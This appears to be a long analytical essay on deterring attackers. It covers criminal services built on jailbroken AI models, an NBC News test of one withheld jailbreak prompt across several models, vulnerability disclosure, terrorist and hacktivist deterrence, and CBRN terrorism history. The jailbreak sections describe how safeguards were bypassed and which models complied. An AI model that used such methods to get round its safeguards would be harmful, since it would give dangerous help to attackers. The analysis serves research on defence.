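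Copying public code can expose an attacker, because defenders can study the same code. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak describes a way to recognise malware by the public code inside it, which is harder to disguise than the text strings that scanners often look for. His company used one such piece of code to find tools that belonged to the North Korean group Lazarus and that hardly any security product had detected. A borrowed tool can therefore lower p as well as the attacker's costs.

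### Criminal services built on AI models

A jailbreak for an AI model may be only a few lines of text, so copying one takes almost no effort. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) found people selling ready-made tools for misusing such models. They studied 14 services advertised on criminal markets in 2023 and 198 applications that anyone could use on two hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. All of them offered help with malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites.

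Hardly any of the operators had built a model. Of the 198 public applications, 174 ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the researchers recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts in all. Some of the paid services used models without safeguards instead. The hidden prompt in one paid service, EscapeGPT, resembled one on a public website. Lin and colleagues found that public jailbreaks could produce output very similar to that of the paid services, so some customers were paying for something they could have had for free.

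The best-known service, WormGPT, took in $28,325 in under two months. But the researchers paid for WormGPT and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same problem. The revenue therefore shows that criminals wanted such a service, but it doesn't show that they got any use out of it.

The services that did work were not very good. In the researchers' tests, they produced 22 programs that compiled and were meant to exploit one of two flaws, but none succeeded. In a survey, participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails the services wrote, compared with 69% of ordinary ones. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of what a similar service could produce now.

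The operators' dependence on other companies' models is a more lasting weakness. By March 2024, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three of the other five had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they used.

### Why criminals often ignore jailbreaks

More recent accounts describe a similar trade. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports on a study of criminal forums, where many sellers offered a mainstream model combined with a jailbreak prompt. Many of the services were short-lived, and buyers argued about their quality. According to SecurityBrief UK, the security company Trend Micro says the sellers who last tend to specialise in bypassing mainstream models' restrictions, which it calls "Jailbreak as a Service".

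Hughes, Collier and Thomas point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) that security companies have a commercial reason to make such a trade sound important. Using a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, they found little sign that AI had disrupted ordinary cybercrime. Most criminals who had adopted it used mainstream products. Skilled criminals mainly used them to look up code and check for errors, while unskilled ones found ready-made scripts more useful. Rapid7, itself a security company, came to a similar view in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), which describes attackers using AI mainly to speed up routine tasks.

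Hughes and colleagues partly credit the models' safeguards. They also think the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack is exaggerated, because newcomers to these forums want company and a place in the group as much as knowledge.

Copying also explains why criminals have so little use for jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues note that this part of the criminal world seldom invents anything. New kinds of exploit come mostly from academics, security companies and governments, and criminals reuse old scripts and templates. An unskilled attacker who can download a working script has little reason to jailbreak a chatbot for a worse one.

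This reason would not apply to someone who wanted help that no forum already offers. The study also covers only the criminal underground, not organised crime groups or states, and skilled attackers may not discuss their methods where researchers can read them.

### One prompt, many models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) illustrates how far a single jailbreak can go. The reporters used one simple prompt to ask several models for dangerous help, including instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

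| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's oss-20b and oss-120b (open-weight) | complied in 243 of 250 attempts |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | complied 93% of the time |
| OpenAI's GPT-5-mini | complied 49% of the time |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | refused all 20 requests |
| Latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok | refused questions about making such weapons |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* describes the prompt as publicly documented. NBC's report says only that thousands of jailbreaks are publicly documented, and it withholds this one because it still worked on several of the models. The test therefore does not show what people could achieve with prompts already in circulation, but it does show that a prompt that works on one model may fail on another, so someone copying a prompt may have to try several models or prompts. Twenty refusals are also too few to rule out occasional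 success. A model that complied 14% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of refusing 20 times in a row.

Someone who copies a published attack needs only one vulnerable model. ChatGPT, for example, switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, which was much easier to trick, after they had sent ten messages in five hours.

For NBC News, Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often seemed correct but appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

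### Publishing, waiting and keeping quiet

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws. Supporters of full disclosure believe that telling everyone, instead of only the maker, is the best way to get a flaw fixed. According to Bilge and Dumitras, these supporters even count on the resulting rise in attacks to pressure the maker. Makers do give priority to flaws that are public or soon will be, but earlier research that Bilge and Dumitras cite found that both Microsoft and Apple had left some flaws unfixed 180 days after disclosure.

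Not publishing has risks too, since attackers used those 18 zero-days for an average of ten months before the public heard of them. Litvak reports in *The OST map* that supporters of releasing attack tools see them as central to training new researchers and as a way for defenders to test themselves. Opponents reply that free tools arm attackers and, in Litvak's account, spare them the cost of development.

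Both sides generally accept that disclosure increases attacks, but they disagree about whether faster repair is worth it. Suppose one group is secretly using a flaw against 100 victims a month, and the maker would take ten months to find and fix it unaided. If nobody publishes the flaw, the group attacks 1,000 people. If publication gets the flaw fixed in a month but copiers attack 500 people in the meantime, the total falls to 600. If copiers attack 5,000, the total rises to 5,100. If nobody was using the flaw, publishing it helps only if someone would otherwise have discovered it later.

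The usual compromise is delayed disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, or once a fix is ready. The maker still faces a deadline, and people who copy the attack find fewer unprotected machines, although many owners are slow to install updates.

Bounties also reward discovery without immediately making the method public. Bilge and Dumitras cite estimates that 10% of the flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007 came through programmes run by security firms, which paid up to $10,000 for an exploit. Private buyers reportedly paid as much as $500,000. A bounty is therefore unlikely to attract someone who only wants the highest price, but it may satisfy a hobbyist who would otherwise have published for nothing.

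Short publication delays should work better for AI models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install anything. But a delay helps only if the developer acts. NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI and published the success rates without the prompt, yet several of the models were apparently still vulnerable when its report came out.

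Lin and colleagues informed the developers and the two platforms, then released all 182 jailbreak prompts so that others could use them to improve filters. Despite the private warnings, about 70% of the criminal applications on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available in March 2024.

When a bounty program keeps submitted methods confidential, as OpenAI's does for biological and chemical jailbreaks, other developers cannot test their own models against those methods, and outsiders cannot check whether the fixes work.

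These compromises do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot fix copies that people already have, so a jailbreak published after 90 days works on them as well as one published on the first day. Secrecy would not protect these models for long either, because their safeguards are much easier to remove entirely, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports.

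## Whether terrorists and political hackers can be deterred

Criminals who copy published methods want the cheapest way to make money, but people who attack for a political or religious cause may accept consequences that would deter a thief, and some are willing to die. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many scholars and officials concluded that threats could not deter such people. Research on deterring terrorism largely began as a reaction to those attacks, according to Sin's *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

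### The case against deterrence

Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, divide the case against deterrence into three claims: terrorists are irrational, they value their political aims far more than anything a state could threaten, and nobody can find them. An irrational attacker would not follow the decision rule, p·V − c − q·F > u, because he does not weigh costs against benefits. If an attacker cares enough about his cause, V outweighs any cost, and if the police cannot find him, q is close to zero.

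A suicide attacker is the hardest case for deterrence by punishment, because he expects to be dead before anyone can punish him. But he still has reason to care whether the attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values success at 100 and his own life at 40. If the attack has an 80% chance of success, he expects to gain 80, which is more than the 40 he gives up. If guards reduce the chance to 30%, he expects to gain only 30 and should not attack. He also has only one attempt, whereas a thief who fails can often try again. Deterrence by denial can therefore work on someone whom punishment cannot deter, unless he regards dying for the cause as a reward in itself.

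Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, cite evidence that terrorists often plan their attacks with great care and patience, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are irrational. Someone with extreme beliefs can still avoid a target where he would probably fail.

### What a terrorist organisation has to lose

A bomber usually depends on other people, who may be less committed than he is. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Davis and Jenkins (2002) treat a terrorist group as a system that includes leaders, foot soldiers, financiers, suppliers and sympathisers. They doubt that inducements would work on anyone as committed as Osama bin Laden, but think that governments may be able to influence some of the others. A rich donor, for example, may care more about his fortune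 and his family's safety than about the next attack.

Davis and Jenkins recommend putting at risk whatever terrorists value, and threatening force against any state or group that helps them acquire weapons of mass destruction. Yet in their report, which *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* quotes, they call deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism. They prefer the term "influence", which also covers persuasion and rewards, so part of their disagreement with supporters of deterrence is about terminology.

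Their argument works best for attacks that need many helpers. If a plot depends on five people and each has an 80% chance of staying in, the chance that all five stay is about 33%. A government could therefore stop the plot without changing the bomber's mind. But a group may be able to replace a supplier who drops out, and an attack with a knife or a car may need no supplier.

Trager and Zagorcheva focus on a group's political aims. A strong attachment to a political aim gives a group something to lose, so even a committed group may be possible to deter. If a group wants self-rule for a region, a government can make progress towards self-rule depend on the group giving up certain attacks or allies. The more the group wants self-rule, the more this threat matters.

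Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. They argue that governments could deter it from cooperating with al-Qaeda and might even get it to provide intelligence about al-Qaeda's local contacts. They warn that using force against several groups at once gives those groups a common interest. The Front signed a peace agreement with the Philippine government in 2014, so it evidently had political aims worth protecting. The agreement doesn't show that threats changed its behaviour, and this kind of deterrence is of little use against a group whose demands no government could meet. It also fails if a group expects to be attacked whatever it does.

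Wilner, in *Deterring Rational Fanatics*, extends the idea of denial to terrorist groups and adds delegitimisation, challenging the religious or moral arguments that supporters use to justify the violence. If an attack disgusts the people a group claims to represent, the group may lose recruits and donations, which lowers V. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader worried about this in a 2005 letter that US intelligence officials published, warning the head of its Iraqi branch that filmed killings of hostages would reduce the group's popular support.

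Wilner also uses the killing of Taliban leaders in Afghanistan to illustrate deterrence. If attacks become rarer or less successful after such a killing, it is hard to tell whether the survivors are afraid or have only lost their most experienced planner.

### Attackers with no organisation

All of these arguments are weaker for someone who acts alone.

| What a defender can threaten | Effect on an organisation | Effect on a lone attacker |
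|---|---|---|
| Donors and suppliers | They may withdraw | He may not need any |
| Territory or political concessions | It may have a lot to lose | He has none |
| Approval of supporters | It may lose recruits and money | Matters only if he wants their approval |
| Death or prison | Leaders may want to avoid both | He may have accepted both |
| Chance of success | It can send someone else after a failure | He may have only one attempt |

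In *Deterrence in Counter Terrorism*, Darnell quotes two conditions that Trager and Zagorcheva set for deterrence. The person being deterred must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must have enough influence on his decision. A government can warn an organisation's leaders, but it doesn't know whom to warn when an unknown person is planning an attack alone. That person can still see a guard or a locked door. Because he has to do all the work himself, obstacles that demand more time or skill are particularly difficult for him.

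### The end of the American hijacking wave

Aircraft hijacking provides better evidence than these arguments, because hijackers had very different motives and governments introduced new defences at known dates. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted 124 attempts on American airliners from 1968 to 1972, but only one in 1973 and ten over the next three years.

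From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. The following month, the United States and Cuba agreed that each would return or punish hijackers. Cuba had been the most popular destination, but the share of hijackers who wanted to go there had already fallen from about 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. Landes attributes the drop to news of how Cuba treated hijackers, some of it from hijackers who had chosen to come home.

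Hijacking for profit ended even earlier, by the end of 1972. In November 1971, a man calling himself D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Seventeen others attempted something similar, demanding more than $300,000 on average, and all failed. Police captured 14 and shot three dead. Courts sentenced 11 of the 14 to an average of 43 years in prison.

To test whether deterrence explained the overall decline, Landes compared the number of hijackings in each quarter with the chance of arrest, the chance of prison after arrest and the length of sentences. He also measured the time and the number of flights between hijackings. A higher chance of arrest, a higher chance of prison after arrest and longer sentences were all associated with fewer hijackings.

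He then used the figures up to the end of 1972 to predict how many hijackings there would have been without compulsory searches or any further rise in the chance of arrest. He predicted 52 to 71 between 1973 and the third quarter of 1976, but the actual number was 11. The new measures therefore appear to have prevented 41 to 60 hijackings (his summary gives the upper figure as 67). He attributes a little over half of this reduction to the searches and the rest to hijackers' greater chance of arrest once they had started.

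Landes's estimates suggest that the risk of arrest deterred hijackers in the United States, even if hijacking was also a fad that was fading. He used hijackings in other countries to measure how popular hijacking was. He estimated that halving the number abroad from 1968 to 1972 would have gone with 19 to 23 fewer in the United States, while raising the chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have prevented 68 to 78. American arrests and sentences also had no clear effect on hijackings abroad, which makes it less likely that their rise merely coincided with the end of a worldwide fad.

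Deterrence was expensive. Landes estimates that the searches cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, without counting passengers' time.

His data also offer a little evidence about people who might seem impossible to deter. Before 1973, 15 of the 60 adults caught for hijacking ended up in mental institutions, compared with two of 12 from 1973 to 1976. If these hijackers had ignored the new risks while others gave up, their share should have risen. Two people are too few for the fall in their share to mean much, but the drop in number from 15 to two is striking because police were now catching every hijacker. Deterrence may not explain the whole drop, since searching passengers also prevents hijackings by armed people who were not deterred.

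### Terrorists compared with other hijackers

Landes did not estimate separate effects for political hijackers. Dugan and colleagues collected records of 1,101 hijacking attempts around the world from 1931 to 2003, with detailed information on 828 attempts up to 1985. They classified a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers used or threatened illegal force to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear. Most of the other hijackers wanted money, a flight to Cuba or asylum.

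They used a statistical model, called a Cox proportional hazard model, of how soon a new attempt follows the last one. In simplified form:

rate of new attempts = baseline rate × exp(b₁ · policies + b₂ · motive + b₃ · circumstances)

A negative b₁ means a policy lowers the rate. For non-terrorist hijackings, b₁ for the early 1973 measures was −0.996. Since exp(−0.996) is about 0.37, the rate fell by roughly 63%. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

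| Type of hijacking | Attempts analysed | Estimated change after February 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | Yes |
| Flights from the United States | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Bound for Cuba | 272 | −62% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |

Dugan and colleagues' figures do not clearly show that the policies affected terrorist hijackings differently from others, although the researchers conclude that only non-terrorist hijackings fell. The best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by almost half. With only 123 cases, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 76% to a rise of about 17%, so the data cannot rule out either a large effect or none. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between terrorists and other hijackers is weak (z = 0.78, when about 2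 is the usual standard).

Location may explain the difference. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the new measures took effect first. Other countries introduced metal detectors later and at different times. Terrorist hijackings fell by an estimated 47%, almost the same as the 48% for all hijackings of flights from outside the United States. Terrorists may therefore have responded much like other hijackers who faced the same patchy defences.

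The effects of these measures are also hard to separate, because metal detectors, the agreement with Cuba and police at checkpoints all came within about a month. It is easier to isolate the effect of an earlier Cuban law, which made hijacking a crime in October 1970. The rate of hijackings to Cuba then fell by about a third, but the law had no clear effect on terrorist hijackings. It took away the reward for people who wanted to live freely in Cuba, but not for hijackers who wanted publicity or the release of prisoners.

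In the same study, the rate of new non-terrorist hijacking attempts rose after several successes close together, which suggests that success encouraged imitation. There was no sign of this among terrorists. Dugan and colleagues also cite Robert Holden's earlier estimate that each successful American hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average. Preventing a successful hijacking can therefore also prevent some copycat attempts.

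The official American definition of a successful hijacking suits criminals better than terrorists. It requires hijackers to reach their destination without being killed or arrested on landing, so it would count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as failures. A terrorist who wants attention for his cause may get it even if police storm the plane. Security that prevents hijackers from escaping may therefore greatly reduce the probability of success, p, for a hijacker who wants ransom but hardly change it for one who wants publicity.

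### When attackers change methods

A terrorist who gives up hijacking may still attack in another way. To see when he will, apply the decision rule to each method separately, with Wᵢ as its value to him:

Wᵢ = pᵢ · Vᵢ − cᵢ − qᵢ · Fᵢ

He chooses the method with the highest value, as long as it is worth more to him than not attacking. A new defence that lowers the value of his favourite method by an amount Δ has one of three results:

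- He continues if W₁ − Δ is still higher than the value of every alternative.
- He switches if another method is now worth more, and that method is also better than not attacking.
- He stops only if every method is now worth less to him than not attacking.

This invented example sets the value of not attacking at zero.

| Method | Value to the attacker | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 60 | 2 |
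| Kidnapping | 45 | 1 |
| Bombing a crowd | 40 | 20 |

If airport searches make hijacking worth 30 less to the attacker, he switches to kidnapping and expected deaths fall from two to one. But if the police then make kidnapping worth 10 less to him, he switches to bombing and expected deaths rise to 20.

The order in which defenders block methods matters because an attacker's second choice can be deadlier than his first. An attacker may rank methods by publicity, cost or familiarity as well as by deaths. Even a group willing to kill many people, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, may have other reasons for preferring a weapon.

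Displacement can still save lives. If the original method kills H₁ people on average, the substitute kills H₂, and a share s of the attackers switch while the rest give up, deaths fall when:

s · H₂ < H₁

Suppose the first method kills 20 people per attack on average. If the substitute kills five, deaths fall by 75% even if every attacker switches. If it kills 30, more than a third of the attackers must give up for deaths to fall.

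Forcing terrorists to switch to a more expensive method can also save lives. A group with $100,000 could carry out ten attacks at $10,000 each, but only four at $25,000 each. If the new method takes longer to prepare, police also have more time to discover the plot.

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993). They used quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicted the count of each kind from recent counts of the others, then estimated how the counts changed when governments introduced a new defence. They could then check whether one kind of attack rose as another fell.

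After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger defences at American embassies also led terrorists, in the long run, to seize fewer buildings but carry out more assassinations. Because hostage-takers need most of their hostages alive, at least for a while, a shift from hijackings to assassinations could increase deaths even if the total number of attacks fell.

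The numbers changed, but these results don't establish that the same people switched methods. Terrorism was changing for many other reasons in the 1970s, and a new group that preferred assassinations could produce the same pattern. Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge a defence only by the attacks it was designed to stop.

Most non-political hijackers had less reason than political groups to switch to another kind of attack. A man who wanted to reach Cuba could not get there by kidnapping an official, so he might well give up once hijacking became too risky, whereas a group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners could get either by taking hostages somewhere else. Searches might therefore reduce hijackings equally among both kinds of attacker but reduce total attacks more among the non-political ones.

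The number of hijackings can also fall while each one becomes more dangerous. *Conceptualizing the Hijacking Threat to Civil Aviation* (2007) describes such a change in the decades before it was published. If a defence deters people who want money or transport, the few who still try may be more dangerous than the average hijacker was before. Dugan and colleagues record no hijackings of flights from the United States from 1992 to 1999 and one failed attempt in 2000. The next incident was the attack of 11 September 2001.

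### Hackers who took sides in two wars

Hacktivists, who attack computer systems for a political cause, usually risk much less than terrorists. If political motives make people persistent, hacktivists should keep attacking as long as the cause lasts and the attacks are easy. Researchers were able to test this after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) studied two kinds of simple attack in the first half of 2022. The first, defacement, replaces a website's contents with the attacker's message. Attackers report their defacements to public archives to gain a reputation. The second floods a website or network with traffic. The researchers measured these floods with decoy computers that looked useful to attackers but did not pass the traffic on to the victims.

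Defacements of Russian sites rose from 0.6% of the world total the day before the invasion of Ukraine to 14.5% on the day of the invasion. One person carried out 178 of the 209 defacements that day. The number of people defacing Russian sites peaked two days later, at only 22, and defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites returned to their usual level after about two weeks. Flooding attacks began to rise about a week after the invasion and declined sharply after roughly a month.

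Ukraine's government had also called for volunteers to join an "IT Army", which posted Russian targets and attack tools on the messaging service Telegram. Its channel attracted more than 300,000 subscribers. The organisers made 40 announcements on 27 February, but after two weeks they were making fewer than ten a day. They posted more targets in May and June, but volunteers replied and forwarded messages much less often. About 31% of the internet addresses on the target lists appeared in the researchers' records of flooding attacks. Only 1.5% of all listed targets appeared among the defacements, and none on the day the organisers posted them.

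Most defacers did not seem very political. About 46% of the messages they left on Russian and Ukrainian sites were for amusement or reputation, and only about 7% supported either country. Two defacers told Vu and colleagues that they attacked largely for fun, although one team's messages were pro-Ukrainian. "I join fast and leave fast," one said. They had begun to run out of easy targets, and one also became afraid of arrest after news coverage of the attacks. The rapid decline is therefore better evidence about people looking for entertainment during a war than about committed activists.

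The war between Israel and Hamas is a better test because more of the defacers expressed a political view. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) uses similar records from two months before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to almost four months after it.

| | Russia and Ukraine | Israel and Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Defacements over about six months | 4,340 of Russian sites, 1,559 of Ukrainian sites | 1,791 of Israeli sites, 25 of Palestinian sites |
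| Highest early daily total | 209 (Russia) | Nearly 140 (Israel) |
| Messages supporting a side | About 7% | About 31% |
| Decline in defacements | Usual level after about two weeks | About five attackers still active after three weeks |
| Subscribers to the main volunteer channel | More than 300,000 at its peak | More than 13,000 |

All but one of the messages that took a side in the second conflict supported the Palestinians. 439 people defaced Israeli sites, but only about five were still active three weeks after the war began. On HackForums, a large hacking forum, posts about the war peaked at around 270 a day and fell almost to zero after two weeks. A Telegram channel called the Cyber Army of Palestine was very active for a month before its announcements nearly stopped.

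The wars continued and the attack tools were still cheap or free, so most participants seem to have stopped because they lost interest, without any new defence or threat of punishment. An ideological message on a website is weak evidence that its author will still be attacking a month later.

The Israeli figures don't prove that strongly committed hackers stop attacking as quickly as others. Vu and colleagues did not separately track the people who left political messages. The ten most active defacers carried out 56% of the attacks, so a few people may have written many of those messages. The studies also cover only easy and visible attacks, so someone who moved on to stealing and leaking documents would appear to have quit.

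A cause may motivate attackers more when it is their own. One of the defacers interviewed about Ukraine belonged to a Kurdish team that had no strong view of that war but said it had attacked Turkish and Iranian sites when those countries were attacking Kurds. The team could have a political motive to attack again in each new conflict, even if it quickly lost interest in any one campaign.

Some groups also persist for years. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) began flooding websites with traffic in March 2022 and was still active in July 2025, when police in several countries raided members and took down its servers. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, the group paid volunteers in cryptocurrency and ranked them on leaderboards. Money and status may have kept people involved after their political enthusiasm faded.

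If casual hacktivists lose interest within weeks, delaying them may be enough. Suppose half of them lose interest each week. An obstacle that takes three weeks to overcome would leave only one in eight still trying, even if all of them would have spent the same number of hours on it over the first weekend. The same delay would have much less effect on a terrorist group prepared to plan for a year.

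## Why few mass-casualty attackers have chosen biological or chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years. Most other people who have wanted to kill many strangers have used guns, bombs or vehicles, which take much less time to prepare. The difficulty of making biological or chemical weapons may have deterred them, or they may never have wanted such weapons. The difference matters because only people deterred by the difficulty would change their minds if the weapons became easier to make.

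### What Aum Shinrikyo was willing to pay

The fullest account of the cult's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), who with colleagues interviewed senior members of the cult in a Tokyo prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises its findings on biological weapons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should bring it about. The turning point was apparently the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

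The cult tried biological weapons first. In 1990 members drove trucks past two US naval bases, an airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid that they hoped contained a deadly toxin. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult made about 450 metric tons of the liquid. It apparently poisoned nobody, including a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax, which it later sprayed from a rooftop and a truck, again without any known human victims. It then went back to the toxin and failed again.

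Aum had money, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked hands-on experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain, and would probably have failed at a later stage if it had. Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that might work.

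Aum worked on chemical weapons at the same time, and these eventually replaced the biological ones. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the home of three judges who were hearing a land dispute against the cult. The judges survived, but eight other people died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *Other Violent Incidents* lists the cases in which a court convicted Asahara, and they include these deaths:

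| Method | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Sarin, Tokyo subway | 13 |
| Sarin, Matsumoto | 8 |
| VX, another nerve agent | 1 |
| Strangling or suffocation | 6 |
| Overdose of anaesthetic | 1 |
| Biological weapons | 0 |

The Tokyo attack also injured more than 5,800 people. Still, 22 deaths was a small toll for years of work. Bleek says only that the cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. If the total was $10 million, each death cost more than $450,000. Aum also set out to make 1,000 automatic rifles, a cheaper way to kill, but it didn't give up its unconventional weapons.

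Danzig and colleagues found that repeated accidents did not deter the cult Aum Shinrikyo (main observations reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). Objections from members did not stop it either. Leaders persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected to violence.

The police had more effect, even though they knew nothing about the weapons. In the autumn of 1990, they arrested three of the cult's leaders for land fraud. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. A minor investigation therefore delayed the programme by more than a year. But police pressure can also prompt an earlier attack. The cult attacked the subway when it learned that raids were coming, apparently to disrupt them.

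### What other attackers chose

Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons. Ouvry, which sells protective equipment and so has a commercial interest in the subject, counts 201,183 terrorist events over 49 years. Explosives featured in nearly half and firearms in 32%. Attackers used chemical weapons 344 times, about 0.17% of the total, and biological weapons 36 times.

Many of the attacks in these totals were not meant to kill large numbers of people, but attackers who did want many deaths also mostly chose ordinary weapons. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people with knives and airliners. In 2016 a man killed 86 people with a truck in Nice. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, recommended biological weapons in his manifesto but used a bomb and guns. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained anthrax or could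 have made it.

One reason is that biological and chemical weapons take longer to prepare than conventional bombs. Fox News quotes a rule of thumb from Danzig and colleagues that conventional bombs take days, chemical weapons weeks, biological weapons months and nuclear weapons years. Aum Shinrikyo spent longer than the estimated months on its biological work and still failed.

### How many tried and how far they got

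*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after the Tokyo attack, several senior politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. Researchers at the University of Maryland have since collected data on incidents involving such weapons. Their first combined database, POICN, contained 517 events from 1990 to 2017 (Binder and Ackerman, *Pick Your POICN*, 2019). It includes failed attempts and plots as well as completed attacks, but only if the motive was ideological.

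Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, gives figures from its successor, which runs to mid-2024.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Events of any kind, including plots | 593 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 |
| Attacks and attempts with a biological agent | 28 |
| Attacks known to have killed someone with the agent | 65 |
| Known deaths from the agents | 546 |

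Fewer than half of the events reached the stage of an attempted attack, and about 23% of the attacks and attempts are known to have killed someone. (Binder's text gives 31.3%, which does not match his counts.) The average is about two deaths per attack. These figures are probably too low, because the number of deaths is unknown for 28 attacks. In an earlier edition of the database, deaths totaled 984, and biological agents caused only 19 of them. The total in either edition covers more than 30 years and is small compared with deaths from ordinary terrorism.

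Many of the attackers were not trying to kill as many civilians as possible. At least 43% of the attacks took place during insurgencies, in which fighters may want to drive soldiers out of a position. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq caused one surge in attacks in 2007, mostly by adding a chemical to truck bombs, and the explosions seem to have killed more people than the chemical did.

Individuals account for 14% of the events and small independent cells for 8%. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, studied these attackers separately and found that they largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. They "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", as Pinson put it in a talk reported in START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*. (START is the Maryland research centre that runs the database.)

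This finding suggests that difficulty does restrain lone attackers, though perhaps before they make any serious plan. Someone who knows he cannot make a biological weapon may settle for a poison or a gun, and the data would not show that difficulty had deterred him. He might become more ambitious if he became more capable. *Gauging the Threat* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2013) suggested that lone attackers could become the biggest threat as technology made these agents easier to acquire.

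### Al-Qaeda's laboratory

Al-Qaeda invested much less in these weapons than Aum did. In a 1999 memo, found on a computer that an American reporter bought in Kabul, its deputy leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader, Asahara, thought American warnings were a trap, but Zawahiri took them as a reason to consider the weapons. Public alarm can therefore attract attackers by making them think they are more likely to succeed, even if their real chance stays the same.

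Al-Qaeda's programme had an early budget of only a few thousand dollars. The US commission on the 11 September attacks reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American science degree, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion of Afghanistan that autumn forced al-Qaeda to abandon the work, and the group isn't known to have rebuilt anything comparable. Because it lost its territory, laboratory and scientist at about the same time, the case can't show whether it would have persisted through failures as Aum did.

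Al-Qaeda may also have chosen to abandon an attack. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that it planned to release a poisonous gas in the New York subway in 2003 and that Zawahiri called the plan off. Nobody has established why. Zawahiri may have doubted that the device would work, or thought the attack too small to follow 11 September.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax through the American post, succeeding where Aum had failed. The letters went to news organisations and two senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. According to Bleek, the sender and Aum are the only known non-state attackers who tried to make biological weapons and spread them through the air.

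The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax for decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating a different scientist, who received a settlement of millions of dollars. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

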